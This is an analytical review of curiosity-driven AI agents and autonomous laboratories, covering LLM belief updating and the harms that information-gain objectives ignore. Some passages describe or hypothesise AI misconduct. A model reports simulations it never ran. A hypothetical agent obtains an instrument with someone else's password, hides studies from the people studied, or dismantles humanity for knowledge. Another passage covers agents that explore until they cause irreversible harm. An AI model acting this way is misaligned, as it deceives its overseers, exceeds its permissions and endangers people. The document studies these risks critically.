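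AutoDiscovery can measure surprise only after running a test. So it arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one grows out of earlier results, and uses past surprises to decide where to look next. It favours the branch with the highest value of

share of surprising results + C·√(2 ln N_parent / N)

where N is the number of visits to the branch, N_parent is the number of visits to the branch above it, and C sets how strongly the search prefers neglected branches. After each test, the program updates these figures all the way back to the root.

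With a budget of 500 hypotheses per dataset, this search found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search methods across 21 datasets. People with advanced degrees in science and engineering were also surprised by 67% of the results that the search counted as surprising. When the search instead used GPT-4o's direct opinion of whether a hypothesis was surprising, the figure was 11%. But the reviewers rated the results of both searches about equally interesting and useful. The search can also earn a reward wherever GPT-4o is confidently wrong, including for finding facts that specialists already know. Agarwal and colleagues accept this because their stated aim is to extend the language model's own knowledge. All the tests analyzed existing data, so a badly chosen one wasted computing time but did no physical damage.

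### How well language models update their beliefs

A program that takes its probabilities from a language model needs that model to respond sensibly to evidence, and so do the many agents that simply prompt a language model for the next experiment.

Filbry and colleagues first checked whether language models' probabilities obey basic rules, such as that the probabilities of an outcome and its only alternative must add up to 100%. A model that gives them 60% and 50% could be exploited, because it would pay 60p and 50p, or £1.10 in total, for two bets that together return exactly £1. When the researchers asked about related events in separate conversations, more than half of the answers were inconsistent for nearly every model and rule. Within a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

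The researchers then invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six experiments for telling them apart. They gave the language model the prior and the exact probabilities behind every experiment, then compared its posterior with an exact Bayesian calculation. When five open models, including Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 32B, had to answer immediately, the probability they gave to the true class ended more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact reasoner choosing its own experiments. Three of the five could also write out their working before answering. With that option they came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the exact reasoner's performance throughout.

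In a harder version, the posterior had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it could not run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the exact reasoner.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that models that reason may no longer need strict surrounding programs like the one in BED-LLM. Their protein test supports a narrower claim, because it supplied every probability that Bayes' rule requires. It measured whether a language model can do the calculation, not whether it can judge how likely a real experiment is to give a particular result. Their version of Twenty Questions checked only whether each model's beliefs were consistent with its own earlier answers.

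In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) studied an agent that chooses which genes to switch off. It picks 128 genes in each of five rounds and tries to find as many as possible with a strong effect, rather than ranking experiments by information gain. The researchers ran it again with shuffled results, so that each gene came with another gene's measurement. On a dataset about an immune-signalling protein, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 59 genes with a strong effect using the real results and 58 using the shuffled ones. Picking at random would have found about 23. The agent's advantage evidently came from what the language model already knew about genes, with the experiments adding very little.

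A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, found 148 genes on the same data but only 23 on a second dataset, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 79. The shuffling made just as little difference to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B.

Newer models have a different problem. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven search problems, such as finding the best ingredients for a reaction. They checked the models' beliefs against a rule that any Bayesian agent obeys: if it expects its estimate to rise or fall after the next result, it should have changed the estimate already. All five models broke this rule in the same way. Their beliefs changed too much after each batch of data, and the early changes partly reversed later.

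The models also explored poorly. Their written reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, but the experiments they chose clustered around conditions already in the prompt. Telling them to explore made no difference, while giving them a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty helped somewhat. When the list of past results was removed from the prompt, so that the models could learn from them only through the tool, their choices came close to those of a standard exploring algorithm. On average, no version clearly beat the best statistical methods.

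Akke and colleagues suggest that this clustering could explain the earlier result with shuffled genes. Shuffling changed the measurements but left the same genes in the prompt, so an agent that stays close to what it has just read would have made similar choices either way. If so, the earlier models may have been sensitive to results but bad at using them to guide a search. Neither study covers the strongest language models of late 2026. Filbry and colleagues saw improvement with reasoning and code, which is a reason to expect some progress since.

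### What would make a language-model agent curious

In the position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that most current agents do not investigate anything. A language model's weights are fixed during use, so raising the randomness of its output, generating many answers or searching through a tree of ideas only draws different samples from the same model. An agent that works this way may try many things, but it does not choose them based on what it could learn from them.

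The paper's example is an agent studying a new material. The sampling version generates varied hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds the failures to its prompt. Like the ceramic agent, the curious version runs the experiment that best separates its competing hypotheses and carries the updated hypotheses forward. The paper breaks this approach down into five commitments and proposes behavioural tests for the first four.

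| Commitment | Behavioural test |
|---|---|
| Predict how the environment will respond to actions | The agent states the outcome of an action beforehand, and the tester compares it with what happens |
| Improve those predictions during the current task | Errors on new cases fall after the agent sees some results, and fall further than for an agent that did not see them |
| Choose actions for the improvement they should bring | Between actions equally useful for the task, the agent prefers the more informative one, and loses this preference when the tester removes the curiosity signal |
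| Keep the improvement beyond the context window, the text the model can read at once | Accuracy survives clearing the context window but not clearing the agent's stored state as well |
| Choose what to investigate | None proposed |

An agent that meets the first four is curious within a domain that people set. The fifth applies only to open-ended agents. When nobody can inspect how a system reaches its predictions, Amayuelas and colleagues would use the tests and not consider its curiosity shown until it passes them. They do not report running the tests on any agent.

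The first commitment excludes some methods described as curious. Curiosity-driven exploration (CDE), a 2025 technique for training language models, is distinct from the similarly named video-game method from Pathak's team. CDE gives a bonus to responses with high perplexity, meaning text to which the model assigns low probability. A strangely worded answer can therefore receive the bonus without revealing anything about the world. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that such variety can be useful because it broadens the search and helps training escape mediocre solutions. They object that the reward measures the language model's output, whereas even the simplest prediction-error reward measures how the environment responded.

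Language models already learn within the context window. Their predictions improve as results accumulate there, and some theorists describe this as a form of Bayesian updating. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that such learning can satisfy the first two commitments. In their view, it fails the third because reading past results doesn't make an agent choose its next action for what it would reveal, and it fails the fourth because the learning disappears when the results drop out of the context window.

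The point about the third commitment is stronger than the one about the fourth. The models that Akke and colleagues tested updated their beliefs and intended to explore, but still avoided the experiments that would have reduced their uncertainty most. The fourth commitment matters less for an agent whose whole investigation fits in one context window. It also has little bearing on how dangerous an agent is, since an agent can do damage long before its context window fills up.

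The verdict also does not rule out systems that have the missing parts built around the language model. Amayuelas and colleagues say that AutoDiscovery and WorldLLM both engage with the first four commitments. WorldLLM revises written hypotheses about its environment and chooses actions where its predictions have been poor. Neither system fully meets the fifth commitment, because people supplied AutoDiscovery's datasets and WorldLLM's range of possible hypotheses. By the same criteria, Murphy's agent and the system by Yuh and colleagues would probably count as curious within a set domain, because they fit predictive equations to each new result, keep those equations outside the language model and use them to pick the next experiment.

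Amayuelas and colleagues cite an experiment on how agents without such additions respond to unexpected discoveries. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three standard tests. Some were files called "solution" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday tasks through simulated apps, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

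| Test | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which the agent opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

The agents might have suspected a trap or considered the solution cheating. To check the first possibility, the researchers had another language model read the agents' reasoning, and it found no case of an agent rejecting the solution out of suspicion. Usually the reasoning did not mention the solution. When the researchers put the solution in the instructions instead, the agents used it and succeeded much more often, so they could understand it. Written reasoning may omit some influences on a choice, but agents avoiding a trap would probably have mentioned it at least occasionally.

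A larger reasoning budget helped gpt-oss-120b use the solution on Terminal-Bench, raising the share of runs in which it did so from 11% to 37%. Adding a file-editing tool improved agents' performance on software repairs but made them less likely to examine a solution they had seen. Three attempts to train agents to investigate surprises failed.

The other models in the study were GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A Reasoning. None of the three was among the strongest models of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to more capable agents. The effect of extra reasoning suggests those agents would notice more.

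### When the probabilities are wrong

An agent's estimate of what it will learn and its estimate of what might go wrong both come from the same forecast of an experiment's outcome. Suppose an agent is choosing insulin doses for a real patient, who may be unusually sensitive to insulin. For a sensitive patient, a full dose would cause a dangerous drop in blood sugar. A very small test dose would be harmless and would reveal whether the patient is sensitive. (So would the full dose, which is why EIG alone cannot decide between them.)

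If the evidence so far supports a 20% chance that the patient is sensitive, the test dose is worth 0.72 bits and the full dose carries a 20% risk. An agent that has overreacted to one reassuring reading might put the chance at 1%, and would then value the test dose at 0.08 bits and put the risk of the full dose at 1%. The same error makes the test dose look pointless and the full dose look safe. An agent that is too uncertain keeps running tests it does not need, which is less serious unless the tests carry risks of their own.

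A separate statistical program can prevent some of these errors, such as updating too far on a single reading, but not the kind in the loose-cable example. If none of the equations on the list allows for a delayed reaction to insulin, the program will give a delayed drop in blood sugar almost no probability, both when it ranks the doses and when it estimates their risk. A safety check that relies on the agent's own forecast will miss the same danger, so the check needs a risk estimate from another source.

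## Harms that information gain does not count

The formula for expected information gain (EIG) uses only the agent's prior and its predictions under each hypothesis. Two experiments with the same prior and predictions get the same score, even if one of them would flood the building. Damage changes the score only if it changes the readings, or if it prevents a later experiment and the agent plans far enough ahead to account for that. The formula also has no term for whether anyone agreed to the experiment.

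Few working systems follow this score alone, so the case against it rests mostly on arithmetic, theorems and the history of human research.

### Tests that nobody can undo

In 1964 Donald Currey, a graduate student studying past climates in Nevada, cut down a bristlecone pine to count its rings, with the US Forest Service's permission. The tree was nearly 4,900 years old, older than any other tree then known. Drilling out a thin core does a tree little harm, but a core can miss the oldest rings. A system that considered only expected information gain would choose felling over drilling whenever the core might miss those rings.

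An agent that plans ahead has some reason to spare a tree, because it can learn less from a dead one. The less the agent discounts future information, the stronger that reason is. Suppose the living tree would give one new bit a year forever, and felling it would give 12 bits at once. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, the yearly bits are worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent fells the tree. With a factor of 0.95, they are worth 20, so the agent spares it.

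The agent also has to know what it would be giving up. Nobody in 1964 could have planned to sequence the tree's DNA, so no list of later experiments would have included it. An irreversible test can destroy the evidence needed to answer questions that nobody has thought of yet, and an agent cannot put a value on those.

### Damage that costs the agent nothing

Harm to other people can leave the agent's ranking of experiments unchanged, as the toxic vapour from the ceramic did. If the 500 °C run also overloaded a circuit shared with the neighbours and thawed their freezer, an agent that predicted this would have no reason to change its plan.

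A curious agent has a reason to be careful with things it hasn't studied, since destroying them would prevent it from learning about them. But this protects only things that the agent knows about and does not yet understand. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), an interviewer asked Schmidhuber whether AI could exterminate people. He said no, noting that people are much smarter than frogs and there are still lots of frogs. He conceded, though, that people have accidentally wiped out many species without knowing they existed. Biologists would have been interested in studying those species.

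### Equipment, computing power and access

An agent can also learn more by getting more resources for its experiments. Suppose it has ten hours and learns one bit an hour, and a second instrument would double that rate. If the agent spends k hours obtaining the instrument and learns nothing in that time, it ends up with 2 × (10 − k) bits. This is more than the ten bits it would otherwise learn, as long as k is below five. For a given k, the information gain is the same whether the agent books the instrument or uses someone else's password to get it.

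An agent that scores only the information it expects to gain in the next hour would never seek access to the second instrument, because gaining access teaches it nothing in itself. Planning ahead, which kept the machine from being dismantled, also gives the agent a reason to seek that access, because it could use the second instrument to learn more later.

Safety researchers call this kind of aim instrumental, meaning that the agent pursues it because it helps with a further goal. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with so many goals that an agent may seek them whatever its final goal is. A narrow question limits this incentive. An agent choosing between four possible faults has at most two bits to gain, and extra instruments are no use to it once it has identified the fault. An agent trying to learn how the universe works does not reach a point where extra instruments stop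 being useful.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue for a more direct link, in which exploration leads to power even when the agent has no further use for it. They start from Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through every possible plan. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, which moves towards the optimal policy π* as the agent learns. The paper takes a standard approximation of empowerment, the agent's influence over its future observations, and splits it into two terms:

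variational empowerment = max over ζ of [−Σ KL(π* ‖ ζ)] + I(actions; resulting history)

The first term measures how far the agent's mixture is from the optimal policy, and it rises to zero as the agent learns. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideal learner also maximises empowerment. In their example, two regions offer the same immediate reward, but one allows more actions. An agent that cares only about that reward would be indifferent, while an empowerment-seeker would pick the region that allows more actions. They warn that the concern extends to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity.

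The equation shows only that the approximation equals the true mutual information for the policy the agent is following when the first term reaches zero. It doesn't show that the agent picks situations where the mutual information is large. For that, the paper relies on an informal argument that high rewards often lie where the agent has the most control. The paper reports no experiments, and it assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, that computing power and memory are unlimited, and that the agent can approximate empowerment tractably.

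Curiosity and empowerment are also different drives, as the example of the fully understood control panel shows. So for an agent that values only information, the calculation about the second instrument is a better reason to expect power-seeking than the paper's equation is.

### People as subjects

Asking for consent can lower an experiment's score. Suppose an agent has two equally likely theories about how people react to an alarming message, and one person's reaction points to the right theory nine times in ten. Each reaction then gives an expected 0.531 bits, the same as the faulty test C. If people who know about the study behave less naturally, so that their reactions point to the right theory only three times in four, each gives 0.189 bits. Telling people therefore reduces the expected information from each reaction by nearly two thirds, and some people will refuse to take part.

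Human researchers have acted on the same reasoning. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the untreated disease progressed. It did not tell them their diagnosis, and after penicillin became the standard treatment, it withheld the drug because curing the men would have ended the observations.

An agent that will need people's cooperation again has a reason to ask for their consent, because people who discover they were studied without it tend to avoid the next study. But the agent also has a reason to hide the study from them. The Tuskegee study went on for 40 years and ended only after a newspaper report. Much research on people is harmless, and a hospital could run an agent for years without this kind of problem. But that would be due to the hospital's rules, since the agent would have scored just as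 high without them.

### Findings that are dangerous in themselves

Some experiments do no harm while running but produce knowledge that does harm afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk that true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka were preparing to publish experiments on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that often kills the people it infects but rarely passes between them. They had found that a handful of mutations could let versions of the virus spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board asked the journals to withhold the details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Whether such a virus is possible is a yes-or-no question, so answering it gives at most one bit of information. An agent choosing experiments by expected information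 gain would rank it level with any other evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

Scoring an experiment by its value of information, meaning how much it improves decisions, does not solve this problem. Free information cannot lower the expected payoff of someone acting alone, because they can always ignore it, but this argument does not hold when someone else can read the result.

Supporters of the flu experiments replied that health officials could watch for the dangerous mutations in wild birds, and knowledge often does help defenders as well as attackers. An agent could also withhold a finding without lowering its score, which depends only on its own beliefs. But the agent would still have the finding, and so would anyone who copied its records. Information hazards are also hard to screen for in advance because they come from results that nobody has seen yet. Careful procedures protect the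 people in the laboratory but don't remove this hazard.

### Why an agent that tries everything gets destroyed

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. The game-playing agents that kept jumping over a skull could recover from dying because the game restarted each time. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and ask what happens to an agent that explores thoroughly in a world where some mistakes cannot be undone.

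Their theorem is about agents that seek reward, which lies between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent could be in any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Let h be the history so far and V^π(h) the discounted reward that the agent's policy π can expect from then on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. V*(h) is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

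V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

as the history gets longer. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap over the agent's lifetime shrink to zero. Both are modest standards, because they compare the agent with the best anyone could do from where it now stands. An agent stuck at the bottom of a pit meets them by default, since no policy could do any better there.

The theorem requires one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven: no course of action leads to a value approaching 1, meaning near-perfect reward forever.

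Cohen and colleagues then prove a lemma they call Try Everything. The lemma applies to any computable policy, any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, and any number of steps m. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will infinitely many times follow that policy for m steps from that situation.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent presses a red button three times and never again. A second environment behaves exactly like the real one until the fourth press and gives perfect reward from then on. A program can simulate this environment, so the agent has to approach optimal performance there too. But it can't tell the two environments apart without a fourth press, so it also stops at three in the second one. There it keeps collecting imperfect reward forever, when one more press would have brought a value of 1. The gap between its performance and the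 optimum never closes, which contradicts the claim that the agent is asymptotically optimal. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of presses.

Suppose the agent keeps getting chances to do something that has at least a probability ε of destroying it. By the lemma, it takes such chances infinitely often, and its probability of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, that bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. The agent can avoid destruction only if such chances stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can no longer reach anything dangerous has lost most of its abilities. They prove a slightly weaker version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, in which the chance has to arise in a fixed share of all steps.

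Under the theorem, any event, not only the agent's own destruction, will either happen or become inaccessible. This implies that the agent will eventually cause a bystander's death unless the opportunity disappears.

The agents to which this applies include two that explore by information gain, BayesExp and Inq. BayesExp switches to information-seeking whenever there is enough to learn. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq normally takes the action with the highest expected reward, but at any step it may instead take the next step of an "expedition", a plan of m steps that it chose because it expected to learn the most from them. The probability that it does so for a particular expedition is the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and a constant times the information Inq expects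 to gain from that expedition.

Inq's total probability of exploring shrinks towards zero as it learns, but it never stops exploring. For comparison, an agent that explored with probability 1/t at step t would explore about seven times in its first thousand steps and 14 times in its first million, and would never stop. BayesExp and Inq try everything whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds.

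The theorem assumes an infinite lifetime and sets no time by which the fatal experiment must happen, so people may switch an agent off long before then. It also applies only to agents that must do well in every computable environment, and a designer can drop that requirement.

### Agents that stop exploring and agents that avoid traps

A reward-seeker that plans perfectly from its own beliefs will sometimes abandon the requirement on its own. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second button never working and 1/4 to it working already, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over all later steps.

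With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button at the start and going back to the first if it fails is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59. That is better than the 0.5 from never trying it. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and it still doesn't pay. The probability that it will never work is now 102/103, so one more attempt is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.46

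which is below 0.5. The agent never tries it again, so if the button starts working at step 150, the agent won't find out.

AIXI can stop exploring in this way, which is why it is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour, given what happens to agents that don't stop. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out. (Their own proposal, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor.)

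Inq explores in the same way as the purely information-seeking agent in the theorem, but that agent avoids traps because it looks further ahead. It compares a trap with everything else it could learn before its horizon, while one of Inq's expeditions counts only the information that arrives within its own m steps. In the example of the archive whose door locks behind the agent, every expedition, however long, ends inside. A one-step expedition goes straight in, because it gains three bits there and only one outside. A two-step expedition collects one bit outside and then goes in, for a total of four.

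Even an agent that never fell into a trap could endanger other people, because a trap is a situation that closes off the agent's own options. Suppose the agent gives the full dose of insulin to the patient who may be unusually sensitive to it, and the patient dies. The death is irreversible for the patient, but an agent with a thousand other patients loses only one source of information, and it learns that the patient was unusually sensitive.

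### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would itself make an AI safe. When he discussed his new company xAI in July 2023, he said that he wanted its models to be "maximally curious" and that such an AI would probably be "pro-humanity", as Fortune (2023) reported. He made the case at greater length in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese news report, he returned to it in an interview that aired that October. His argument runs roughly as follows:

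1. An AI built to understand the universe will be curious about everything in it.
2. People are more interesting than what would be there without them.
3. The AI would learn more by watching humanity develop than by using the same resources for something else.
4. So it will want humanity to survive and prosper.

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander disputes the first premise. Developers can only reward an AI for behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals would produce that behaviour during training. For example, an AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system would explore jungles and icy moons. Once it was powerful enough, it might prefer to empty the solar system, because it would then know everything there was to know about it.

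Zvi Mowshowitz raises a similar worry in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026). Musk expects a curious AI to wonder where humanity will go, and Mowshowitz replies that the question is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere".

The EIG formula assumes that an experiment reveals θ without changing it, and both objections describe cases where the experiment changes θ. Suppose θ is whether humanity will exist in a hundred years, and the agent considers the odds even. If it only compares its uncertainty before and after acting, it can gain one bit by wiping people out. A correct calculation would score that action at zero, because the answer is certain once the agent has chosen it, so observing the outcome adds no information. The objections therefore apply to an agent whose training rewards it for being certain, but not to an ideal information-seeker.

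In support of the second premise, Musk argued that humanity is more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined, according to Fortune. Patel accepted that people are more interesting than rocks but asked whether they are more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity. He said that wiping out humanity would free up only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots, all of them alike, and that the AI would lose the information associated with humanity. Mowshowitz asks why an AI that valued variety wouldn't make its robots different.

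Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the point more concretely in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are responding to Schmidhuber's theory, which rewards an agent for finding simple explanations of what it has observed. Such an agent could build huge numbers of devices that each turn a short hidden number, called a seed, into complicated output, and then reveal the seeds. Each seed would be a simple explanation for a long, puzzling record, and the devices could supply these explanations far faster than people could supply art or science. Yudkowsky raised this objection with Schmidhuber after a talk in 2009. For an agent that maximised EIG, the seeds would be like the settings in the faulty machine's log. Someone would have to exclude them, and also decide whether people's lives count for more than their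 fingerprints, which Alexander suggests might turn out to be the most complex thing about people.

The third premise has to hold for as long as people want to survive, but an agent that learns well will have less and less left to learn about humanity. Schmidhuber, who expects curious AI and is relaxed about it, said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* that AIs would be fascinated by life until they understood it, and would then find other AIs more interesting. Musk could plausibly reply that humanity keeps changing and so will keep surprising the agent. But the agent would still compare what it could learn from those surprises with what it could learn by using the Earth for something else. In Alexander's scenario, it eventually takes the planet apart to build a particle accelerator.

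An AI that keeps people alive could still treat them badly. Alexander suggests that an AI interested in both human happiness and suffering might let half the population flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. An even split is normally the most informative design for a given number of subjects when measurements in the two groups are equally noisy. He also doubts that leaving society intact would be as efficient a way to study it as dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that free and happy people are an inefficient use of resources for an AI that cares only about truth.

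In the October interview, Musk compared people's future position with that of chimpanzees, which humans mostly leave alone in the forest. But humans have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories and infected them with hepatitis, because researchers were curious about the results and chimpanzees are so similar to humans.

Schmidhuber is optimistic for a different reason. He told The Hindu that space offers a billion times more sunlight than the Earth, so curious AIs would move away and have little to do with people. He also thinks serious conflict arises only between those who share goals and have to compete for them. This addresses part of the worry about resources, but it doesn't help people while the AIs are still here and, by his own account, extremely interested in them.

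Musk told Patel that his plan offered only probabilities, not a guarantee, and that trying was better than not trying. He thinks nobody could control machines with a million times more intelligence than all living things, so the best anyone can do is give them good values. In 2023 he added that directly programming morality raises the question of whose morality to use. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that governments could instead ban the development of such machines.

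Alexander shares Musk's discomfort about picking one group's values, but points out that anyone who builds a maximally curious AI also picks its goal, and can't change it later. An AI that follows orders can be told to be as curious as possible, and then told to stop if it starts dissecting people.

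## Agents running experiments in laboratories and on live computer systems

Agents already run experiments on real laboratory equipment and live computer networks. Unlike an ideal information-seeker, they experiment to complete a task people give them, such as making a protein more cheaply or finding a weakness in a computer system. As far as published accounts show, none of the agents described below ranked its experiments by expected information gain. Their record matters because many of them acted without anyone reviewing the specific action first.

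### From plan to robot to result

The University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory jointly run the A-Lab, which makes and tests new materials around the clock. Sisson (2026) describes a night there in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. Robots mix powdered ingredients into a slurry, spin it with zirconium beads and bake it in industrial ovens. An instrument then scans the product with X-rays, and another measures how well battery materials conduct ions. An AI agent interprets the readings and proposes the next round of experiments. The lab completes these rounds about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

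The A-Lab operates with no people in the room, but people still set the direction of the research and decide what to test next. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the lab, wants better materials, though he is also interested in whether an AI can act like a scientist.

Before a laboratory robot can run an experiment, the plan has to be translated into commands the robot can follow, which is slow work. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) introduces AutoLabs, a system at the laboratory that does this translation. The scientist chooses the question and states the experiment's goals, and AutoLabs turns those goals into instructions for a particular robot.

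An agent makes more of the decisions when it also designs the tests. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The researchers chose the objective of lowering the cost of making proteins outside living cells, so information was useful only as a means to that goal. GPT-5 designed the reaction mixtures, the laboratory ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The cost fell by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark, and the amount of protein in each litre rose by 27%.

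### AutoDNA

In November 2026 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a paper in *Nature* on AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment. 江 (2026) explains in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, a report for a Chinese science newspaper, that experts usually configure a self-driving laboratory's instruments, fix the procedure and write the rules for improving it, then add AI to a few of the steps. In AutoDNA, a group of specialised agents handles the whole sequence. They search the literature, pick the reagents, design the protocol, write code for the instruments, run it, analyse the result and revise the protocol.

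The team wrote a plain-language description of what each instrument can do, with a standard way of calling the instrument from code. Another part of the system checks the agents' programs, tracks each instrument's state and schedules the work. The hardware has to position its tools to within micrometres and handle millionths of a litre of liquid.

In one demonstration, AutoDNA encoded digital data as a DNA sequence, synthesised and preserved the DNA, then sequenced it and decoded the result. This took 11,382 hardware operations, and the recovered data matched the original. A run of that length needs very reliable machines. If each operation had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, only about one run in three would finish without a failure.

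Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, replenished supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The person who requests an experiment may not need much expertise, but the system still depends on the expertise of those who set it up. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no cells or animals, and Turner cautions that they do not show that a novice could use such a laboratory for dangerous work.

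AutoDNA's agents choose the steps to reach a goal set by the user. They revise a protocol to make the requested procedure work better, rather than to decide between hypotheses. AutoDNA tests the agents' code in a simulation before the instruments run it, which can catch errors such as an instruction to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument.

The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks criticised this arrangement in *Nature*'s news report on the study. "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop," he said. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, largely conceded the point, replying that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety plan with additional guardrails, including explicit human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments. A flawless protocol for making something harmful would also pass the simulation, even if the simulation were improved.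 In a commentary on the paper, James Zou therefore separates operational safety from biosecurity and asks for each proposed experiment to be screened.

### Animals and people as subjects

Exin Therapeutics, an American biotechnology company, says it let an agent choose a gene therapy and inject it into the brain of a live mouse with epilepsy. ynet's *ה-AI חשש לפגוע בעכבר; המדענים נאלצו למצוא מודל אחר* (2026) reports that the first Anthropic model the company picked had refused to carry out the procedure because it might harm the mouse, so the scientists had to find another model.

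A refusal like this works as a review only if it is final. Here, the people who wanted the experiment could replace the model that objected, so choosing a willing model amounted to approving the experiment.

Agents have also run whole studies with human participants. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes this work and lists safeguards for agents that work with little oversight. The system sets hard limits on how long the agents' code can run and how much storage it can use. It also checks every software package they request for signs that it is malicious, and screens the language models' responses for material unrelated to the study. These measures protect the computers from the agents. Judging whether a question might distress a participant would still require an ethical review of the study itself.

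### Faults that people repair and errors that agents build on

The A-Lab's robots can't always fix problems that occur at night. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, everything stops, and a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in remotely, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. In the A-Lab's early days, its team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

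Faults that let an experiment continue can produce misleading results, unlike a jam that stops the work. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) mentions contamination, mixed-up samples, gradual drift, ambiguous instructions and failures that give no signal. A drifting sensor led the ceramic agent to rule out a hypothesis that was still possible, and contamination could cause the same error in a biologist's agent.

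An automated laboratory can run its experiments properly and still misinterpret the results. In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction.

Agents also make mistakes when they look things up. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, September 2026) describes an AI chemistry agent that was looking up whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small error and carried on. Mukherjee asks what happens when an agent bases its next decision on a wrong answer. A small error can affect which tools an agent calls next and what evidence it uses.

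*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines a common way this happens. In a silent failure, a tool call appears to succeed, but the information it returns is inadequate for the task and nothing adequately discloses the limitation. Suppose a database returns the first 20 of a molecule's 35 recorded side effects, and liver damage is number 28. All 20 entries are correct, but an agent that takes them for the full list will conclude that the molecule is safe for the liver, and may then skip the test that would have shown otherwise.

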